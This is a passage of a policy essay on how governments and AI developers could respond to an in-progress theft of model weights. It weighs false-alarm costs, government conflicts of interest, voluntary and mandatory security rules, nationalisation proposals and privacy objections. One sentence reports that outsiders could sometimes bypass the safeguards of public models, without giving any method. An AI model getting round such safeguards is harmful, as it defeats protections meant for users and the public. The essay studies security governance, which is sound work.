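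Each organisation should have a duty officer, a named person on every shift with the power to act. Callers must prove who they are, because a fake call from "the FBI" would be an easy way to take a rival offline. A code agreed beforehand would be enough. There should also be a second means of contact in case the first is down or the intruder can read it. Australia lets its ministers agree to an intervention orally, but finding three of them still takes longer than calling one officer who already has permission.

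The parties can test these arrangements once or twice a year by staging the theft of a dummy file, without telling the people on duty, and timing each step. The first exercise will probably turn up problems like a wrong phone number or an engineer who lacks the right password, which are easy to fix beforehand but not during a real theft.

Authority given in advance should also expire. The whole agreement might last a year. An emergency block might last four hours, after which the developer decides whether to extend it, so that officials cannot leave a customer cut off by doing nothing. The connection should not reopen automatically, though, because a thief could just wait. After each use of the authority, somebody who took no part in the decision should examine the evidence the officers had at the time, and the parties should count the false alarms so they can tell whether the triggers are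 too sensitive.

### What would a false alarm cost?

The outages of November 2026 showed how easily a fault can look like an attack, and that well-informed people could still disagree days later about which it was. At least eight American systems failed between 12 and 17 November, according to The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026). In one case, the aviation authority stopped flights nationwide after a flood of network traffic. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that the authority traced a nationwide ground stop to newly installed routers. On 18 November Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the failures were separate incidents connected with maintenance, "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack". Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, still found the timing too coincidental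 and wanted intelligence professionals to challenge that conclusion.

The cost of reacting to a false alarm depends on what the developer turns off. If the developer earns $50 billion a year, taking its whole service offline costs roughly $5.7 million an hour, and more if a hospital or a bank depends on it. Stopping a training run on 100,000 chips costs $300,000 an hour if each chip costs $3 an hour. The developer would also lose the work done since its last regular save and the time needed to restart. But cutting the outside connection need not stop the training, because the chips mostly exchange data inside the building. Blocking one network address might delay a backup and cost $10,000 in staff time.

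A step is worth taking when the chance that the alarm is real (*p*) multiplied by the loss the step would prevent (*L*) exceeds the step's cost (*C*), or *p* > *C*/*L*. If preventing the theft is worth $1 billion, going offline for an hour is worthwhile when at least one alarm in about 175 is real, and blocking an address is worthwhile even when only one in 100,000 is.

Frequent false alarms can make going offline automatically cost more than it saves. If an alarm goes off every day and a real theft happens once in five years, about one alarm in 1,800 is real. Going offline each time would cost about $2 billion a year, twice the value of the model it protected, while blocking the address would cost less than $4 million. Automatic limits should therefore cut off as little of the network as possible, and people should decide on any step that would stop the service.

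Responding to a real intrusion can also cause harm. Stone and Satter reported in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* that the discovery of hackers on the platform led to a block on updates to running applications, so staff could not install fixes just as a new batch of serious software flaws became public. A developer that locks down its servers in a hurry could leave itself open to a second intruder in the same way.

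The $1 billion is a placeholder, and the right figure depends on who is asked. Most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people other than its developer, so a developer that counts only its own losses will act too rarely. Officials may act too often because they do not pay for the outage.

### Customer, regulator and opponent

Officials may also have reasons of their own to put pressure on a developer. The same government can buy a company's models, regulate them and fight the company in court, as happened with Anthropic in 2026.

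The dispute began when Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, the Pentagon issued the supply-chain designation that Judge Lin later struck down. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also moved to remove the company from all military work. According to Business Standard, other parts of the government, including the NSA, kept working with Anthropic.

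The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so Anthropic could have received an urgent warning from one part of the department while another part was trying to drive it out. In June, a different department gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and did not explain the threat. After such a year, any company's lawyers would want to know whether a demand to shut down a server was really about security, and on the fast line, asking could take longer than the theft.

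The developer needs a fact it can check without trusting the caller, such as an address and a time, rather than a bare statement that national security is at stake. The agreement could require every emergency request to include at least one such fact, with a written explanation to follow within a day.

It would also help to separate the officials who handle emergencies from those who negotiate contracts, and to bar each group from using what it learns for the other's work. The Super Intelligence Force instead brings together the intelligence director, a regulator and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who spoke for the department in its dispute with Anthropic. This may suit a body that writes policy, but it would be a poor choice for one that decides whether a company must go offline.

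Companies that do sell to the Pentagon face another conflict, because the White House memorandum NSPM-11 bars them from disabling or altering an AI system the military depends on without government approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) expects such principles to become contract requirements. The rule is understandable, because a commander cannot rely on a tool that its maker might switch off mid-operation. But during a theft, the developer may want to shut down the servers that run the military's copy. It would then need approval from officials who may be hard to reach, and the theft could continue while it waits. It might need approval again after the theft to add safeguards to the military version.

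The Pentagon could avoid most of this by running its copy of the model on separate servers, so that the developer can disconnect its public service without affecting military users. If the two share servers, the Pentagon could use the contract to approve defined emergency steps in advance and require the developer to notify a military duty officer as it takes them. Blocking one foreign address should not need approval, because it leaves the model running.

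The emergency agreement should also be separate from any purchase contract. Otherwise, a developer that lost its contracts under NSPM-11 might receive warnings only under an exception, which the head of the agency must personally report to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. An official who expects to have to defend an exception may choose not to grant it, and the developer would then lose its warnings over an unrelated dispute.

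Cloud providers have mixed motives too. Amazon supplies and invests in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models, and its researchers' findings led to the Fable 5 order. A provider in that position should be able to block an address quickly when an official reports a suspected theft and the logs contain evidence of it, but not to disconnect a competitor on its own suspicion.

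## Should states have more power to intervene?

An agreement signed in advance by the developer would solve much of the problem in the California example, but the United States currently lets the company decide whether to sign. Critics of this policy want changes ranging from binding security rules to government control of AI research, while civil-liberties groups think the intelligence agencies already have too much freedom to act.

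### Voluntary partnership

The Trump administration expects developers to protect their own models and offers help to those that want it. The executive order of 2 June refers to working "collaboratively with the private sector" (quoted in EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). That week Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that companies have a responsibility to safeguard their models against exploitation (Stassis, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step (Fortune, 2026).

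The best argument for voluntary partnership is that the developer knows its network and can change its defences in an afternoon, whereas a regulation can take years to write. The developer also has a strong commercial reason to protect weights that were so expensive to produce. And a company that trusts officials is likely to call them early, while one that fears a penalty may call its lawyers first. The quickest response in the California example, six minutes from the first call to the block, depends on that trust.

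On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four layers of control that each company promises. The company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure that they do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor will check it again, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports.

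These promises are mainly about what a model might do, and none of the passages The Tribune quotes deals with model theft. An auditor could still check how well a company guards its weights. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document creates no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so one company's auditor might try to copy a dummy weights file while another's never asks about theft. Serious testing would be possible if independent evaluators had access to developers' internal systems, which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for in December, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

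Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Basu (2026) summarizes the terms more drily in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

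#### When a company says no

Companies can legally decline to take part, and signatories face no penalty under the accord for neglecting their promises. The government can still apply pressure in other ways, as it did to Anthropic in June when the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* describes an administration that abruptly reversed course after learning that outsiders had got into restricted models and could sometimes bypass the safeguards of public ones, and calls for a coherent strategy instead. A voluntary system backed by improvised orders leaves companies unable to tell what officials will demand and officials unsure whether their orders are legal.

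Competition is a bigger difficulty. Suppose two rival developers could each isolate their weights from outside networks, but doing so would delay each company's next model by two months. Both might prefer that they both do it, but neither wants to be the only one to fall behind. A warning from the NSA does not change that. The companies could agree to act together, perhaps at the regular standards meetings the accord provides for, but nobody would check that they had kept their word, so each would have to trust the others.

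The strongest evidence against relying on developers is their own admission that a determined state could probably breach their security. But this does not show that a law would have kept the state out. Some of the hardware that RAND thought necessary did not exist in 2024, so companies could not have installed it even if regulation had required them to.

### Requiring better security

A security law could make every developer bear the same delay, so that careful developers would no longer be at a disadvantage. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA before she joined the White House, said in December that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more", Gupta reports. In her published remarks, she does not specify what the law should contain or who should enforce it.

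Brianna Rosen, research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, addresses her request mainly to the government. According to Newmoney, she thinks the industry has moved too slowly after years of warnings. But her remedy is closer cooperation, and a developer could accept all the government help she wants and still decide not to isolate its network.

Former officials who appeared before the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July wanted more counterintelligence work. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the committee that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier developers. H.R. McMaster, Trump's first-term national security adviser, said counterterrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American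 companies. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, made a similar point about private targets and also wanted tougher action against chip smuggling. Seth Jones, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said many US states were poorly equipped to follow Chinese spying.

None of the four is quoted as asking for binding security rules. Their proposals would help most against a bribed or planted employee, because the FBI, unlike an AI company, can follow a foreign intelligence officer who is trying to recruit an engineer. The White House has told national security agencies to help protect AI, but it has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one in its recent orders on quantum computing, according to Defense One.

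The most detailed proposal comes from Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, would set the rules according to how dangerous a model is:

- **Low risk.** The developer would face no regulation beyond a little public disclosure.
- **Intermediate risk.** The developer would have to publish information and test for safety, and the state would enforce secrecy around the weights and other sensitive material.
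- **High risk.** The government would audit the data centres, classify the model and the methods used to build it as state secrets, and vet the staff.

A task force of executives, independent scientists and security officials would set the thresholds, based on abilities such as strategic planning and acting without supervision. Arnold wants the government to share the cost, which he calls a "strategic co-investment". He also supports the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill that would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a security playbook for the most sensitive systems.

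Customers could still use a model whose weights were secret, since they never receive the weights. Staffing would be harder, because developers employ many foreign researchers who could not easily get an American security clearance. Excluding them might harm the country more through lost talent than it helped by protecting secrets. Arnold observes that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve in months. He treats this as a reason to start at once, but it also means that the first generations of models under his system would run in buildings that do not meet its standards.

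#### What RAND learned from other industries

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at RAND studied how the United States has made other industries take security seriously. They say they compared seven sets of security rules, but their overview lists eight, covering nuclear plants, chemical sites, electricity, health records, payment cards, cloud services for the government, and two kinds of information held by federal contractors. They also reviewed the literature and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few of the interviewees worked at an AI developer at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

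The study found that successful rules need an overseer with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or rewards. Where one of these is weak, companies comply less. The electricity industry had voluntary standards for years, but some firms did not follow them fully, and in 2005 Congress gave the industry body power to penalise those firms. The office that enforces the health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches rose. Some merchants with serious flaws passed the payment card industry's checks because the scanning tools missed the flaws.

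The chemical industry's experience suggests that passing a law is not enough. The Department of Homeland Security did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and the statute behind the plants' security rules expired in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce them. Guidance that old would be of little use to an AI developer, whose current servers did not exist ten years ago.

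Mitch and colleagues consider four approaches practicable for AI and rate each one:

| Approach | Who would run it | What would make developers comply | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, created by Congress | Inspections, government break-in tests, fines, suspension of operations | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | The General Services Administration | Losing the right to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
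| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Losing the certificate, and bad publicity | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | No regulator | Market pressure | Low | None |

The ratings are the team's judgement. The team could not say which approach keeps intruders out best, because there was too little public data on how secure companies are under the existing rules. It does not recommend any of the four, because the choice depends on how dangerous frontier AI is likely to become. A government that expects a catastrophe has reason to choose compulsory standards, while a less worried one may not want to pay for them.

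The study also gives the main argument against compulsion. Strict rules may favour large companies that can afford them, and may slow American developers while their Chinese competitors carry on. Congress could spare small firms by regulating only the most capable models, but the rules could still slow American developers. That delay would be easier to accept if better security kept the models out of Chinese hands, since a developer that is two months faster but has its weights stolen has not gained much of a lead.

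### A power of last resort

Security standards would reduce the number of thefts, but the company would still decide what to do during one. The enforcement tools in the RAND study are meant for companies that break the rules, and the AI Kill Switch Act would apply after a catastrophe. No prominent American proposal seems to include a power designed to stop a theft in progress. Australia has such a power, though it was not written for AI developers. The case for giving states this power is strong, because most of the people a stolen model could hurt have no say in the developer's decision.

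Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion. Officials report a possible theft and ask the developer to take its service offline for 18 hours, which would cost about $100 million. The developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the alarm is real. Going offline would save it an expected $50 million, which is less than the cost, so it sensibly refuses. For the country as a whole, the expected saving is $550 million, more than five times the cost.

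Mitch and colleagues found this reasoning behind the rules for nuclear reactors and chemical plants. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a chemical site that raises such concerns, and a plant's owner has little commercial reason to spend enough on their safety. Making the developer pay for the harm would in theory have the same effect as a power to intervene. But victims would struggle to prove that an attack used the stolen copy, and their claims could exceed what the developer can pay.

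One objection to giving states more power is that officials do not understand AI systems. A columnist at Semafor argued that the private sector knows far more about AI safety than the government does. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for rebuilding the government's expertise immediately. Officials who took control of a training cluster could easily break it. Microsoft made much the same objection to Australia's law.

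This is a good reason not to let officials take control. They need much less knowledge to order a developer, or the owner of its data centre, to block one address for four hours. Such an order could still be wrong, but if the government had to pay for the damage whenever the alarm proved false, officials would have a reason to check first and ask for the smallest step that would work.

A rescue power might also make companies careless, as insurance can. The effect depends on how often rescues succeed and who pays for them. Suppose officials stop one theft in ten, and each attempt costs the developer the same $100 million in lost service. On average, the power saves the developer a tenth of its $1 billion loss, or $100 million, which only offsets the cost of the attempt. The developer therefore has as much to lose from a break-in as before and no reason to spend less on preventing one. If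 the government paid for the outage even when the theft was real, a break-in would cost the developer less than before, and it might well cut its security budget. Compensation should therefore cover only false alarms.

These objections rule out a broad power to take over a developer's network but leave a good case for a narrow power to order a disconnection. The benefit would be modest. In a theft over the fastest line, an order would arrive no sooner than a request. The power would help when a theft takes hours and the developer refuses to act. Nobody knows how common that would be, since there is no public case of a developer refusing such a request during a theft.

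### Development under government control

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the future of AI. OpenAI had fired him as a researcher that April. He says this was partly because he had warned its board about weak security, but OpenAI denies that this was a reason. He predicted that AI would become so important militarily that the US government would take charge of developing it by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a start-up could not keep its weights from Chinese intelligence, and that only the state could vet staff and protect buildings well enough. He did not insist on formal nationalisation, and suggested that the developers might instead work for the government much as Lockheed Martin does.

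The idea soon had official support. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In April 2025 Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had earlier written a report for the State Department, examined what such a government-backed project would have to get right.

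Arnold quotes Gladstone's description of leading laboratories as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". Gladstone found that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre, and that Chinese components might provide hidden ways in. It also described an attack that reconstructs a small model's architecture from the power its hardware consumes. Gladstone thought that Chinese intelligence could probably already access model weights, although no theft has been publicly confirmed.

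These findings do not show that the government should run the research, because a state laboratory would have to buy many of the same components and its chips would leak the same signals. Arnold relies heavily on Gladstone's evidence but concludes that a full Manhattan Project may not be necessary.

A government project would have one advantage in an emergency, because the officer who learns of the theft and the engineer who can stop it would work for the same employer. But governments lose secrets too. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project, even though its sites were guarded and its staff were vetted.

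Other critics of the project include Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a race for control of advanced AI would invite Chinese sabotage. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, argued in December 2024 that a single Western project would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would put too much power in too few hands.

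Aschenbrenner has since founded an investment firm named after the essay. His deadline has not yet passed, but American policy has so far left each company in charge of its own models.

### Keeping the agencies out

An agency that searches a developer's network for a thief may gain access to the private conversations of millions of people. Civil-liberties advocates fear that emergency powers will outlast the emergency and that officials will use them for other purposes.

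Good evidence supports this fear. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that the FBI had improperly searched material collected under section 702, the foreign surveillance law, more than 278,000 times. Some of the searches concerned people arrested during protests in 2020. The FBI later tightened its rules, which suggests that oversight can work, though in this case it worked only after the searches had happened.

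The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, criticised the White House memorandum that offers developers partnerships with the NSA. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC objects that the memorandum replaced a Biden memorandum whose accompanying framework banned certain uses of AI and required safeguards for others. The new memorandum has no such framework and refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although the law also protects noncitizens in the United States. EPIC is concerned with how agencies use AI and does not discuss sensors on a developer's network.

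When Congress was debating cybersecurity in 2009, Gregory Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology told senators that the companies that run private networks should monitor them, and that no government body should. He was talking about communications networks in general, years before chatbots, but a developer's connection is also a private network, and it carries more intimate material than most.

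The worry about concentrated power goes beyond monitoring. A government that could both read what people ask an AI model and order the model offline would have considerable influence over anyone who depended on it, including journalists and political opponents. The developer might be unable to object. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about mass surveillance of Americans, and a company that relies on the NSA for warnings may find it harder to refuse a customer like the Pentagon.

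The best reply to the privacy objection is that intruders threaten privacy too. A foreign spy who can reach the weights may also be able to reach users' conversations, and no inspector general would review how the spy used them. Catching the spy seldom requires officials to read conversations, and limits on how officials use and keep the data they collect would further reduce the risk to privacy.

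Nojeim's position is compatible with Neuberger's, because a law could require developers to monitor their own networks closely and let a civilian agency inspect their security. No intelligence officers would need to be on the premises. The case for putting a government sensor on a company's network weakens as the company gets better at detecting and stopping theft by itself.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

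Several of these disputes are about facts that developers and officials could find out fairly cheaply. A developer could isolate one research team from outside networks for three months and measure how much slower it works. The NSA could try to steal dummy weights from companies that agree to the test, which would show whether better defences stop a skilled attacker and whether officials know enough to ask for the right connection to be cut. Officials could also count how often developers ignore their warnings. If developers almost never do, a new power to compel them would add little.

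The harm a stolen model would cause is also a question of fact, but one that is much harder to answer in advance. Mitch and colleagues point out that AI, unlike nuclear energy or electricity, has little history of security failures that hurt the public. Lawmakers therefore have to guess, and their estimates differ enormously. Someone who expects a stolen model to cause $10 billion of damage will accept interruptions that seem absurd to someone who expects $10 million.

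Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose everyone accepted that isolating the weights would delay each new model by two months and cut the yearly chance of a theft from 10 percent to 5. An official who cares most about staying ahead of China might reject the delay, while one who cares most about preventing attacks on hospitals would accept it. Experiments also cannot show how much privacy people should give up for a small gain in security, or whether a private company or an elected government should make the final decisions about a model that could harm people who never chose to use it.
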